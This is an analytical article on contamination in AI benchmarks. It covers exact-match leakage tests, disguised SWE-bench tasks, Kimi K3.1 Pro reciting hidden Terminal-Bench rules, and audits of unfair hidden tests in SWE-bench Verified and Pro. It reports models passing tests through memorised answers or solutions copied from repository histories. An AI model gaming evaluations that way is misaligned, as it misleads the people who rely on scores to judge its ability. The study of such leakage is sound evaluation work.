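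Exact matches can still mislead when a benchmark's items resemble each other. WinoGrande consists of pairs of sentences that differ in one word and have opposite answers, so a model given one sentence can predict the other. All four models produced exact matches for between 12.6% and 14.4% of it, including two that had almost no matches on most other benchmarks. The researchers do not count these matches as evidence of leakage.

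The method will also miss some leaks, because a model that learned the problems in a different order or in paraphrased form might never write an exact copy. ERNIE's 96.3% on HumanEval and 6.9% on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions, are therefore minimum figures. They are also not comparable with each other, because the researchers took four outputs of up to 1,024 tokens for each HumanEval problem but only one output of up to 256 tokens for each MMLU question.

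### Should a leaked item score zero?

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* estimates how much leaked items raise the models' scores by recalculating each score with every leaked item marked wrong. ERNIE's average over the 20 benchmarks falls from 85.17 to 68.55, which moves it from first to last among the four models. The other models lose between 1.3 and 5.0 points.

This method understates what a model can do, because a model that has memorised an answer might also have been able to work it out. Marking memorised tasks wrong reduces the formula to (1 − *c*)*p*. The model with *c* = 0.2 and *p* = 0.60 would score 0.48, although it would have scored 0.60 on a clean benchmark.

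When most of a benchmark has leaked, the adjusted score is almost useless as a measure of ability. ERNIE solved all 164 HumanEval problems, including the only six that had not leaked. The adjustment counts only those six as solved but still divides by 164, so ERNIE's score falls from 100% to 3.66%.

The table shows ERNIE's scores on leaked and other items separately, calculated from the published figures, for three benchmarks: OpenBookQA (school science), GSM8K (school mathematics) and GPQA (graduate-level science). As before, the inflation is *c*(*q* − *p*).

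| | Leaked (*c*) | Correct on the rest (*p*) | Correct on leaked items (*q*) | Published score | Score with leaked items at zero | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 85% | 97% | 99% | 99% | 14% | 1 point |
| GSM8K | 80% | 86% | 92% | 91% | 17% | 5 points |
| GPQA | 35% | 50% | 76% | 59% | 33% | 9 points |

ERNIE's score was inflated least on OpenBookQA, even though that benchmark had the most leakage, because ERNIE also got nearly all the unleaked questions right. On GPQA, it did much better on leaked questions than on the rest, where it scored 50%, about what the other three models scored on the whole benchmark. We would expect this pattern if memorisation had raised ERNIE's score.

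If we leave out leaked items instead of marking them wrong, ERNIE averages about 84 and keeps first place, while the other models stay at about 78 to 80. The change in ranking therefore depends on giving leaked items zero credit.

ERNIE may still not be the best of the four. If it memorised some of the remaining items without reciting them exactly, its score on those items would be too high, and its adjusted score could be too. The adjusted score also varies with the marking rule. On HumanEval+, it is 79% if we mark an item wrong only when the model reproduced both text and solution, and 1% if reproducing the text is enough.

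It could also be unfair to clean models. WinoGrande counts towards the average and accounts for more than a third of the points that DeepSeek's and Hy3's models lose, even though its matches are not evidence of leakage.

Marking leaked items wrong is a reasonable penalty for contamination, but it measures ability poorly. The researchers could measure inflation better by checking how the three other models did on the GPQA questions that ERNIE recited. If those models also scored higher on these questions than on the rest, part of ERNIE's 9 points would be due to easier questions and not to memory.

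### Comparing old tasks with new ones

A model can't have memorised a task that did not exist when its training ended. Researchers can therefore look for memorisation by comparing its pass rates on older and newer tasks. This method doesn't require the model to recite anything, but it is reliable only if the two sets of tasks are equally hard, which they rarely are.

In *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4-mini passed 46.8% of SWE-bench Verified but only 17.3% of 110 newer tasks. It would be wrong to call the 30-point gap inflation, because developers had reviewed the Verified tasks and removed many with faulty tests or unclear descriptions, which tends to raise the pass rate. SWE-bench Pro is also a different benchmark from Verified, and even a model that had seen neither would probably score much higher on Verified. tianpan.co nevertheless treats one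 model's scores of 93.9% on Verified and 45.9% on Pro as a sign of contamination.

As with MaxxBench, testing an older model on both sets would help to rule out a difference in difficulty. But if the newer model's score dropped more, it might only have had more practice with the kind of task in the old benchmark, which can raise a model's score even if it has never seen the benchmark's items. *Training on the Test Task* (2024) examined 56 language models and found that newer base models did substantially better than older ones on two popular benchmarks. That advantage disappeared after every model had trained on the same amount of material similar to the benchmark tasks.

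A cleaner comparison uses new, unpublished tasks written to match the old ones. According to tianpan.co, the Retro-Holdouts project did this for TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that people often answer wrongly. It found that the scores of 20 models were inflated by up to 16 points.

Matching the new questions to the originals is difficult, and if the new ones are slightly harder, every model will look contaminated. Writing a matched SWE-bench task would be especially laborious, because it needs a real codebase, a bug and a set of tests. The result would also reflect both memorisation and overfitting. Testing a commercial model usually means sending the tasks to the company that runs it, and the position paper *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* recommends treating test data as leaked from that moment.

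### The same repository under different names

Instead of writing new tasks, researchers can disguise the old ones. Chen and colleagues built a system called SchrodingerRepo, which changes how a SWE-bench task looks without changing the bug. It makes four kinds of change:

- It rewrites the issue in other words.
- It renames the project's files, classes and functions. Django's `QuerySet`, for instance, might become `LedgerSuite`.
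- It changes the order of functions within a file.
- It rewrites the code near the bug so that it behaves the same but looks different.

For the last two kinds of change, the researchers ran the original tests to check that everything that used to work still did, and that the bug was still there.

| Model | Original tasks | All four changes | Drop | Drop from renaming alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
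| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | 8.4 points | 7.4 points |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | 11.2 points | 6.4 points |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 6.0 points | 6.0 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% | 14.4 points | Not tested |

Renaming caused most of the drop in scores. Rewording the issue made no difference to the two GPT models and lowered the score of DeepSeek's model by 2 points. Gemini was tested on only the 300 tasks with the strongest evidence of leakage, so its figures are not comparable with the others.

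The models also needed many more steps. DeepSeek's model took about 100 actions per task instead of 46, and more than 80% of the extra actions went into exploring the repository. On one Django task, an agent needed 217 actions instead of 37 but arrived at the same patch, so it could still fix the bug but had more trouble navigating the code.

Disguising a task does not seem to make it much harder in itself. Renaming could make tasks harder for anyone, because good names explain what code does, and even a programmer who had never heard of Django would struggle with a database query class called `LedgerSuite`. Chen and colleagues tested this with GPT-5.4-mini on the 110 newer tasks, all created after the model's release. It passed 17.27% both before and after the changes, and the number of actions rose by only 8%, compared with 76% on SWE-bench Verified.

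This control is useful, but it is small and covers only one model. The 17.27% pass rate is 19 of 110 tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.4-mini lost about a quarter of its passes after the changes, and a similar loss here would be four or five tasks, or about four points. If the original and disguised versions gave different results on 11 tasks, the standard error of the drop would be three points, so a real loss of four points could occasionally show up as zero.

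Even if the disguise adds no difficulty, the drops may reflect familiarity with Django and the other projects rather than with the benchmark's tasks. Chen and colleagues tested for knowledge of the tasks themselves in a separate experiment. Human experts showed each model the issue a little at a time, without the code, and checked whether it produced details it had not been given. They found evidence of leakage on more than 65% of tasks for every model tested.

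That figure includes cases in which the model named only the right file or function, which it could do without having seen the task. Song cites a study by Liang and colleagues in which models recalled file paths up to 76% of the time for SWE-bench tasks and up to 53% of the time for files from outside the benchmark. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the models recalled part of the patch or the tests on more than 18% of tasks, which is much harder to do by guessing.

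With a gap of 35 points between learned and unlearned tasks, as in the first example, learning 18% of the tasks would inflate a score by about 6 points, and learning 65% would inflate it by about 23. Chen and colleagues could narrow the range by comparing each model's losses on the tasks it could recall with its losses on those it couldn't. If the losses were about the same, familiarity with the repositories would be the better explanation.

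### Hidden rules in Kimi K3.1 Pro

Hidden tests, like solutions, can leak. In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro, a further trained version of its Kimi K3 model (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). In early November, Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker of R40 Research reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro had information about rules from the hidden tests of Terminal-Bench 4.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks for agents.

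In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Schaeffer and Räuker found that K3.1 stated such rules in 23.3% of its attempts, as if they were part of its instructions, while Kimi K3 never did. When they edited a task so that it contradicted one of the rules, K3.1 kept following the old rule. A model that was only guessing what tests usually check would have had no reason to ignore the new instruction.

The Xinxu AI and GAIR researchers repeated the experiment in two ways. In the first, both models solved the tasks, and an AI judge looked for hidden rules that appeared in neither the instructions nor the output of the model's tools. In the second, they made the model begin its reasoning by listing the instructions it had received.

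| Tasks on which the model stated a hidden rule | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| While solving the task | 9 of 63 (14.3%) | 1 of 63 (1.6%) |
| When listing its instructions | 34 of 66 (51.5%) | 6 of 66 (9.1%) |

One task requires a four-part harmony in the style of a Bach chorale. The hidden test checks how high and low each voice goes, but the task description does not give the limits. K3.1 listed all four ranges correctly. This suggests memorisation but does not prove it, because K3.1 could have learned the standard ranges for choral voices from music textbooks.

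A remembered rule can also affect the result. While working out a measurement correction, K3.1 left out an extra step because it decided that its instructions forbade it, even though it saw a physical reason to include it. The task contained no such instruction. The answer was within the range that the hidden test accepts.

Kimi K3 provides a baseline for how often a similar model outputs a hidden rule by chance or the judge makes a mistake. If the two models were equally likely to output hidden rules while solving tasks, a gap as large as 9 to 1 would occur only about 2% of the time. K3.1 may be somewhat better at guessing, as the stronger model, but this would not explain why it followed a rule that the task contradicted.

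The two models share the same base, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), so K3.1 probably learned the rules in its later training. That training included much more reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and its developer rewards successful attempts, often identified by running tests. If the tasks included some from Terminal-Bench, or close copies, the model could have learned a hidden rule from the rewards without reading the test. This would be a leak through scores, like the overfitting in the previous section. It is a less likely explanation for precise details such as four vocal ranges, which would take a lot of trial and error to discover. Nothing published so far establishes how K3.1 learned the rules.

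It is also unclear how much K3.1 gained from hidden rules. Moonshot reports a score of 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0. If the model benefited from hidden rules on only 14.3% of tasks, they raised its score by less than 14.3 points, because it would have passed some of those tasks anyway. The gain could be larger if the model also used rules that it did not mention. The results on listing instructions suggest that it had memorised many more rules than it mentioned while working.

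### Low scores and memorisation

A model with a low score may still have memorised part of the benchmark. Under the formula, a model that has memorised 20% of the tasks and passes 5% of the others scores only 23%, and 18 of those 23 points come from memorisation.

Of the four base models, DeepSeek's had the lowest HumanEval score, 12 points below Hy3's, yet it reproduced slightly more of the solutions. The difference in recall is small, but a reader who judged memorisation by the scores would have suspected the wrong model.

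A model can also memorise something and still fail. On the second Astropy task in Song's study, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote nearly the same patch five times without analysing the problem. The patch differed from the gold patch, and all five attempts failed. Song suggests that the model had memorised a different solution, perhaps from an online discussion. GPT-5.2 reproduced the right lines of the Django login fix but put them in the wrong place, so its patch would earn no credit on a benchmark whose tests caught the mistake.

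High scores are not a reliable sign of memorisation either. ERNIE scored 97.5% on HellaSwag, a benchmark in which the model chooses the most plausible continuation of an everyday situation, but the researchers found no item in it that the model could reproduce in full.

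## When hidden tests demand what the task never stated

A memorised detail helps a model most when a hidden test checks it but the task description leaves it out. A solver that doesn't know about this hidden requirement can do everything the task asks and still fail.

### Unseen inputs and unstated rules

Many hidden tests check only what the task states. The `median` task covers every non-empty list of numbers, so [7, 7, 1] is a fair hidden input. Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write in *RELIC* that "test instances may be hidden, but task requirements should not be". They audited the tests in CooperBench, a benchmark in which agents add two interacting features to the same codebase, while using it to test their system for teams of AI coding agents. Four of the faults they report are as follows.

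| The task description | The hidden test |
|---|---|
| Asks for JSON and CSV, two data formats | Also requires a third format, YAML |
| Names a parameter `compress` | Calls it `compression` |
| Asks for error handling | Requires the exact text "Editing failed" |
| Allows colons or hyphens as separators | Rejects input that mixes the two |

The first two tests are clearly unfair. Nobody could infer YAML from a request for JSON and CSV, and the second test contradicts its own task. The others are harder to judge. One way to decide is to ask whether two careful programmers could both do what the task asks and still get different results on the test. A program that reports "Could not edit the file" has handled the error just as well, so the third test is unfair by this standard. The fourth probably is too, although some programmers would reject mixed separators without being told. Du and colleagues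 class the fourth as an ambiguity, not a definite defect.

A careful programmer would also infer requirements from the existing code. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) describes a scale for grading tests in SWE-bench and similar benchmarks. A test is "reasonably specified" if it adds only what a careful reader would infer, such as a standard error type or a pattern the project already follows. It is "mildly overspecified" if it accepts only one of several valid choices, such as an exact message or a particular order. By this standard, even "Editing failed" could be a fair requirement if the project already used that message for the same failure.

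Tests that require an unstated function name are harder to defend, because a solver can't look up the name of a function that doesn't exist yet. Even very simple tasks can have this fault. *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (2026) points out that the descriptions in MBPP, a benchmark of short Python problems, omit the function name, so strict grading fails correct answers that use a different one.

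### The same problem in a programming course

Instructors can easily give students the function names that hidden tests use by providing a template. *Reading Between the Lines* (Wrenn and Krishnamurthi, 2021) describes a course that did this for most assignments. Specifying everything the functions should do is harder. For example, instructors would have to say what the mean of an empty list is, since students might reasonably expect either an error or zero.

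Wrenn and Krishnamurthi read the questions that students in this accelerated introductory course posted to its help forum in autumn 2020. On 12 programming assignments, students asked 230 questions about what their programs should do with particular inputs. Of these, 110 were about behaviour the assignment had left open, and about as many were about behaviour it had specified. The open cases included inputs the assignment did not cover (58 posts) and inputs with more than one right answer (60 posts). For example, a list has more than one mode, or most common value, when two values tie.

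The students also had to write tests, and they often made them too strict. In one assignment, a function had to sort short messages by relevance, but the task did not specify the order of equally relevant messages. Many students wrote tests that expected one particular order. A tool called Examplar marked these tests as invalid because programs the instructors knew to be correct failed them. At least six students wrongly concluded that the input could never contain equally relevant messages. A fair test would have checked that the list was sorted and accepted any order among ties. The course had already devoted two assignments to tests of this kind, so the skill is evidently hard to learn.

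Examplar's method is also a good way to check a benchmark. The makers of SWE-bench ran each task's tests against only the gold patch, which cannot show whether the tests would reject a different correct solution. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) reports an audit of 2,265 tasks from SWE-Gym, a collection of similar tasks for training AI agents. The auditors were two AI models, which could call a test too strict only if they had run it on an alternative fix and it had rejected that fix. They found such a fix for 1,091 tasks, or 48%, and agreed on 963 of these. Running the tests proves that they reject the alternative fix, but the models still had to judge whether that fix was correct.

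### 82 faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified was meant to exclude tasks with such faults. In 2024, three software developers reviewed each of 1,699 candidate tasks, and according to *Autonomous Code Review* (2026) the screening removed 68.3% of them. In February 2026, OpenAI reported a new audit of 138 tasks, out of the remaining 500, that its model o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every fault they found. The reviewers judged 59.4% of the 138 tasks to be seriously flawed.

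| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| The tests enforce details of one particular solution | 35.5% | 49 |
| The tests check functions that the description does not mention | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other | 5.1% | 7 |
| Total | 59.4% | 82 |

The 59.4% is 82 of the 138 tasks that OpenAI audited. OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model often failed, so tasks with unfair tests were more likely to be included. The 82 tasks are 16.4% of the full 500. The true share may be higher, since nobody audited the other 362 in this round, and tests that are too weak would rarely make a model fail. A model that failed all 82 and passed everything else would score 83.6%, only 2.7 points above the top score at the time, 80.9%.

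One of the overly strict tests is for a task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. A user had complained that pyreverse, which draws diagrams of a program's classes, ignored type hints, the notes in code that say what kind of value a variable holds. The human who fixed this wrote a helper function called `get_annotation`, which the new tests import by name but the issue never mentions. If a model solves the problem without a function of that name, the import fails and none of the tests in that file can run. Jimenez and colleagues' filter for missing names did not catch this task. A fairer test would have run pyreverse on the example in the issue and checked the diagram.

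A task from SymPy has the other common fault. SymPy's function `nthroot_mod(a, n, p)` looks for numbers *x* such that *xⁿ* and *a* leave the same remainder when divided by *p*. The task description contains only one issue, which is that the function misses the answer 0 when *a* is a multiple of *p*, as in `nthroot_mod(17*17, 5, 17)`. But the pull request that fixed this also resolved two other issues and made the function work when *p* is not prime, and its tests cover all three issues. OpenAI found that models often fixed the described issue correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

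Correcting the tests can turn a failure into a pass without any change to the solution. *Longtail-SWE* (2026) gives an example from a project in Erlang, which can store text in more than one way. The task was to accept a second form of text in a certain setting, but the tests also required the program to convert text that was already in the first form. Once the tests no longer included that requirement, three patches that Anthropic's Claude Opus had written for the original version passed.

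### A name from the future

Some models pass tests that require a name the task never states. OpenAI first suspected contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. OpenAI gives the example of a Django task whose tests require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the description does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the phrase "`edit_only` parameter maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2". Django did add the parameter in version 4.1, and OpenAI concluded that the model knew the release notes, which list the changes in each version.

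Knowing the name `edit_only` could be enough to turn a failure into a pass, and the model could have learned it from Django's public documentation without remembering the gold patch or seeing the benchmark. This differs from the ordinary advantage of knowing a project well, because a programmer working on the issue at the time could not have looked up `edit_only`. Django had not released it yet.

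Hidden requirements increase the effect of contamination. If the tests require a name that the task never states and that is almost impossible to guess, memorization can account for nearly the whole pass rate on that task.

Hidden name requirements also complicate experiments that test for memorisation by renaming things. *ALIAS* (2026) tested models on tasks in TLA+, a language for describing how a system should behave. On 78 tasks with a hidden required name, 11.3% of answers were correct with the original descriptions and none were correct after the researchers replaced the names with random ones, which no model could know. On 33 tasks that stated every required name, the figure fell only from 68.5% to 61.2%, a drop that could be due to chance. A large drop after renaming may therefore mean that the new names are impossible to guess, not that the model had memorised the old tasks.

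### Telling the solver enough, but not too much

The obvious remedy is to add the missing information to the task description, but this can give away part of the solution. *Between Spoilers and Guesswork* (2026) examines how much a benchmark needs to reveal. It proposes disclosing only the new names that the solution defines and the tests use, or the reverse. A solver can choose any other name without affecting the result.

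One of its examples is a SWE-bench Pro task that adds a function to Ansible, a tool for managing computers. The short hint gives the function's name, its parameters and the file it belongs in. The full hint is 13 times as long and leaves the solver less to work out, because it also specifies which system command to run, which language settings to prefer and which error to raise.

The shorter hints seem almost as useful. On 131 SWE-bench Pro tasks, GPT-5.6 Luna solved 91 when given only the shared names, which averaged 1.2 per task. With broader selections, averaging up to 17.2 names per task, it solved between 92 and 95. The model attempted each task only once per selection, so a difference of one to four tasks could easily be luck. Hints about names don't help with the SymPy task, where the missing information is about behaviour.

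Even a good hint changes what the benchmark measures. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) distinguishes resolving an original issue from resolving a curated description of it. A model that receives a list of requirements doesn't have to work out what a vague bug report means, which is part of a maintainer's job.

Sometimes the agent is at fault for a wrong name. In *FeatureArc* (2026), agents extended the same program over several stages, and some of their code failed because it lacked a name that the tests needed. About three quarters of these names were in the specification for the current stage or an earlier one, so the agents had missed them. An auditor who sees an import error therefore has to check whether the task gave the name before blaming the test.

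### Passing tasks that are broken

When OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. It withdrew that recommendation in July 2026, after its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the newer benchmark's 731 public tasks were broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks, which then went through two separate reviews. In one, AI agents ran the tests and inspected the code, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken (27.4% of all 731). In the other, five software engineers examined each flagged task, and the group judged 249 broken (34.1%). Neither review covered the tasks that the filter had passed, so both may have missed some broken ones.

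Over eight months, the best pass rate on these tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3%. The leading model failed only 19.7% of tasks, which is less than the share that were broken, so it must have passed some broken ones. Those made up at least 7.7% of all tasks if 27.4% were broken, and at least 14.4% if 34.1% were. The table gives the same calculation in numbers of tasks.

| | Agents and researcher | Engineers |
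|---|---|---|
| Broken tasks | 200 | 249 |
| Tasks the model failed | 144 | 144 |
| Broken tasks it passed, at least | 56 | 105 |
| Tasks whose main fault was weak tests | 30 | 69 |
| Tasks with another main fault that it passed, at least | 26 | 36 |

These are minimum figures. If broken tasks were no harder than the rest, the model would have passed about 80% of them, or 160 to 200 tasks.

Weak tests are one explanation, because "broken" includes tests that check too little as well as tests that require too much. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) discarded 33 tasks because their tests were too weak. One task was to add a cache, which stores data so that a program can get it again quickly. The tests covered only error handling, so a cache that never stored or returned anything would have passed. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) reports that even an empty patch passes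 two tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

But weak tests cannot easily account for all the passes. Even if the model passed every task whose main fault was weak tests, it must also have passed at least 26 or 36 tasks with some other main fault, as the last row shows. Some of those may have had weak tests too, since the engineers often found several faults in one task. In others, the model may have guessed what the tests required, for instance by following the project's conventions for naming functions.

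The model may also have remembered the answer, as with `edit_only`. OpenAI's earlier probes found much less recall on SWE-bench Pro than on Verified, so memorisation is a less likely explanation for most of the passes, though still a possible one. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the change histories in the projects' repositories, which requires no recall.

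OpenAI could narrow down the possible explanations by publishing pass rates for each type of fault. If models often passed tasks whose tests require an unguessable name, memory or copying would be the likely reason. If most passes were on tasks with weak tests, the scores would be too high for a reason other than contamination.

### Wrong patches and unwelcome ones

Researchers can measure how often weak tests accept wrong patches by writing better tests and grading the same patches again. *SWE-ABS* (2026) did this for SWE-bench Verified. An AI model first wrote tests for lines near the repair that the existing tests never ran. The system then created plausible but wrong patches that still passed, and wrote more tests to catch them.

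The new tests strengthened 251 of the 500 tasks and rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of the 11,041 patches that had passed before. The five leading agents' scores fell by an average of 14.6 percentage points, and all of the top 30 agents changed rank. An earlier system, UTBoost, also used an AI model to write additional tests, but according to *SWE-ABS*, it strengthened only about ten tasks and lowered the leading agents' scores by 0.7 points.

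The large difference between the two systems could mean that UTBoost missed many wrong patches, or that some of the new tests are too strict. Anyone who writes tests by looking at the gold patch may accidentally require details specific to that patch. *SWE-ABS* includes a step to prevent this, but the reliability of its 19.8% figure depends on how well that step works.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had people review patches instead of running more tests. In a study published in March 2026, four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects reviewed 296 patches by AI models without being told who wrote them. METR concludes that the maintainers would not have merged about half of the patches that passed the tests.

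That estimate accounts for the maintainers' inconsistency. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had actually merged, and accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided the AI models' acceptance rates by 0.68, so a rate of 34% would become 50%. After this adjustment, the automated scores were still about 24 points higher than the maintainers' acceptance rates.

Maintainers rejected some of the patches because they failed to fix the bug or broke other code, but rejected others because they were badly written or did not follow the project's conventions. Human programmers can usually revise a patch after a maintainer comments on it, but the models had only one attempt. The newest model METR tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so today's models may do better.

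METR found little sign of the opposite error, in which tests reject valid patches. Maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found a valid patch on only one issue. This is compatible with OpenAI's finding of 82 faulty tasks, because a task can have unfair tests and still receive a patch that is wrong for another reason. METR's models, some from 2024, probably made more real mistakes than newer ones, and OpenAI picked out tasks that a strong model kept failing. As models get better at the fair tasks, unfair ones will make up more of their remaining failures.

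### Faulty tests in a private benchmark

Outsiders were able to find or confirm most of these faults because the tasks were public. OpenAI did not create SWE-bench Pro, but it could compare each task's description with the tests, the gold patch and the models' attempts. OpenAI had helped create SWE-bench Verified, so its audit of that benchmark was partly a check on its own work, but anyone can look up the pylint and SymPy tasks to see whether the audit was right.

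OpenAI's figures cover only the public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, which also has tasks from private repositories. If the benchmark's creators built both sets the same way, the private tasks probably have similar faults, but outsiders can't check.

With a private benchmark, only the owner and people the owner trusts can compare the tests with the task descriptions. A company whose model takes the benchmark may see the descriptions and its model's patches as they pass through its servers. It might notice that a description is vague, but it can't tell which interpretation the tests require. Everyone else sees only scores, and if several strong models all stop at around 84%, the scores don't show whether the remaining tasks are difficult or broken.

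Benchmark owners have some reason to look for faults, since a benchmark with a bad reputation is little use. But a thorough audit is expensive, and any faults they find cast doubt on scores they have already published. OpenAI needed at least six engineers per task for one benchmark and five for the other. Benchmarks with tasks written from scratch still need auditing. *TestJack* (2026) found ambiguous descriptions in 29 of the 113 tasks in DeepSWE, although the official tests do not always penalise solvers for choosing a different interpretation.

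It also matters whether others can check the audit. Du and colleagues excluded 183 of CooperBench's 652 pairs of features and reported that their system passed 371 of the remaining 469, or 79%. It had passed only 21 of the excluded pairs, so it would have scored 60% without exclusions. Removing only the 111 pairs with definite defects would have given a score of 72%. They applied the same exclusions to competing systems, but they had a clear interest in which pairs they removed, and they did the audit while their system was running. Readers can check the exclusions because CooperBench is public and the paper lists the faults. Anyone who thinks "Editing failed" was a reasonable thing to expect can restore those 11 pairs and recalculate the score.

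## Ways to keep a test set unseen and still open to checking

Readers can check Du and colleagues' exclusions because CooperBench is public, but a company could train a model on it for the same reason. Anyone who owns a benchmark faces this dilemma, which rests on three premises:

1. Outsiders can check a result only if they have the data.
2. Data that outsiders have can end up in training sets.
3. A test that a model has learned measures less than it used to.

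In practice, all three have some exceptions. Without those exceptions, a test set's owner would have to choose between scores that nobody can check and scores that soon lose their meaning.

Outsiders can use a sample of a benchmark's tasks to check whether the descriptions are clear and the tests fair, though they need every task to rerun the whole benchmark. They can also send their software to the benchmark's owner, who runs it on private data and reports the result. This supervised access lets them learn how well the software does, but not whether the tests are good.

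Publishing test data makes models more likely to learn it, though companies can filter known benchmarks out of their training data. Models can also learn private tasks if these leak, either by accident or through the servers of a company whose model is being tested.

The harm from releasing test tasks also depends on when they are released. Jarmak (2026, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*) writes that a pass supports a claim about ability only if the solution doesn't depend on having seen the answer before. A benchmark's owner can therefore test today's models, publish the scores, and then release the tasks. The scores stay valid, although the tasks become less useful for testing later models.

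Delayed release requires some trust in the owner until the tasks come out, but a hash, like the one in Berkeley's fuzz test, would reduce it. The owner could publish a hash of the private tasks with the first scores. When the tasks came out, anyone could recompute the hash and confirm that the owner hadn't changed them.

### Full release

SWE-bench Verified was public from the start. OpenAI released it in August 2024 and stopped using it in February 2026, so it was useful for about 18 months. In that time anyone could rerun it, read its tests or write better ones.

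Scores kept rising after OpenAI abandoned the benchmark. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) gives the top score on 1 September 2026 as 97%, or 485 of 500 tasks. The leading system must therefore have passed at least 67 of the 82 tasks that OpenAI had found seriously flawed. It may have guessed some of the unstated requirements, but it seems unlikely to have guessed nearly all of them.

Checking results can take a lot of computing resources even when the tests are fully released. To run the public part of SWE-bench Pro, the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, had to build 731 containers from 2.3 terabytes of files, according to its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. Each task had eight processors and could run for up to 100 minutes.

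Some new benchmarks are still fully public. In *SWE Atlas*, Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues (2026) released 284 tasks on answering questions about code, writing tests and reorganising code, along with the grading software and the instructions for the AI judges. They compared models' submissions with the reference solutions for the test-writing and reorganising tasks and found no clear sign of memorisation. This result applies only to the models they tested, so a model trained after the release would need a new check.

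### Three sets with different access

Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, divided their 1,865 tasks into three sets.

| Set | Tasks | Where the code came from | What outsiders get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 731 | 11 public repositories | Tasks, tests, solutions and scores |
| Held-out | 858 | 12 other public repositories | Neither tasks nor scores in the 2025 paper |
| Commercial | 276 | 18 private codebases bought from startups | Scores only |

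As in SWE-bench, the researchers took real changes from each project's history and split each one into tests and a gold patch. They kept only larger changes, averaging 107 lines across four files. People then rewrote the task descriptions, listed the requirements and the names the tests use, and removed tests that seemed irrelevant or too broad. Even so, OpenAI later estimated that about 30% of the public tasks were broken.

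All the public and held-out tasks come from projects with copyleft licences, which generally require anyone who distributes a modified version to share its code on the same terms. Deng and colleagues expected companies to avoid training on such code for legal reasons. But the code is on GitHub, and nothing technical prevents a company from collecting it. OpenAI's early probes found less memorisation on SWE-bench Pro than on SWE-bench Verified, though Pro was also newer. In its April 2026 announcement of GPT-5.5, OpenAI noted that labs had seen evidence of memorisation on the public set, as *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) points out.

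The paper gives scores on both the public and commercial sets for two models.

| Model | Public | Commercial | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 41.8% | 15.7% | 26.1 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42.7% | 9.1% | 33.6 points |

Deng and colleagues attribute these gaps to the difficulty of business code rather than to contamination, and the two sets were not meant to be equally hard.

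The held-out set would give a fairer comparison because the researchers built it to mirror the public one. If a model passed about 80% of both sets, the standard error of the difference would be about two points, so a gap of more than four points would be unlikely to come from the choice of tasks alone. The real margin of error would be wider, since the tasks come from only 23 repositories and a model may be unusually good at one or two of them.

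Each use of the held-out set also exposes it, because the companies whose models are tested receive the descriptions and code. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues contrast this with the SAT, the American college admissions test. Students remember little of the SAT after taking it, but a company can log every question its model receives.

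### 24 public tasks and 76 private ones

A newer benchmark keeps most of its tasks private. Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, describe 100 tasks by engineers from the freelance network Toptal. The engineers made them as follows:

1. An engineer who knew a codebase proposed a change, with a task description and a plan for grading it. The change could not be a fix for a bug that someone had already repaired in public.
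2. A reviewer approved the draft or sent it back.
3. The engineer wrote the solution and the grader, then ran Claude Opus 5 on the task five times.
4. The grader had to give the engineer's solution full marks and the unchanged code zero. For 35 tasks it also had to accept a different valid solution, and for 30 it had to reject a patch that cheated.
5. The team compared every task with 499,647 records from 93 public datasets and found no duplicates.

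The fourth step addresses a weakness of SWE-bench, which ran its tests on only one correct solution per task. The team also watches the original projects in case someone independently publishes the same change.

Toptal has released 24 of the 100 tasks, with their graders and results. If it had chosen them at random and an outsider found nothing wrong with any of them, that would practically rule out a fault rate of 30%, like SWE-bench Pro's. A smaller number of faulty tasks could still go undetected. If ten of the 100 were faulty, a random sample of 24 would miss all ten about one time in 18.

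A sample is less useful for checking a ranking. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% on the full set, with a margin of 4.7 points either way, and GPT-6 Astra scored 63.7%. With only 24 tasks, the margin would be about ten points. An outsider could rerun the public tasks to check whether Toptal reported those results correctly, but would still have to trust Toptal's results for the other 76.

Nearly all the private tasks are changes to public open-source projects. Models have probably seen those projects in training, but they should not have seen the solutions to the tasks.

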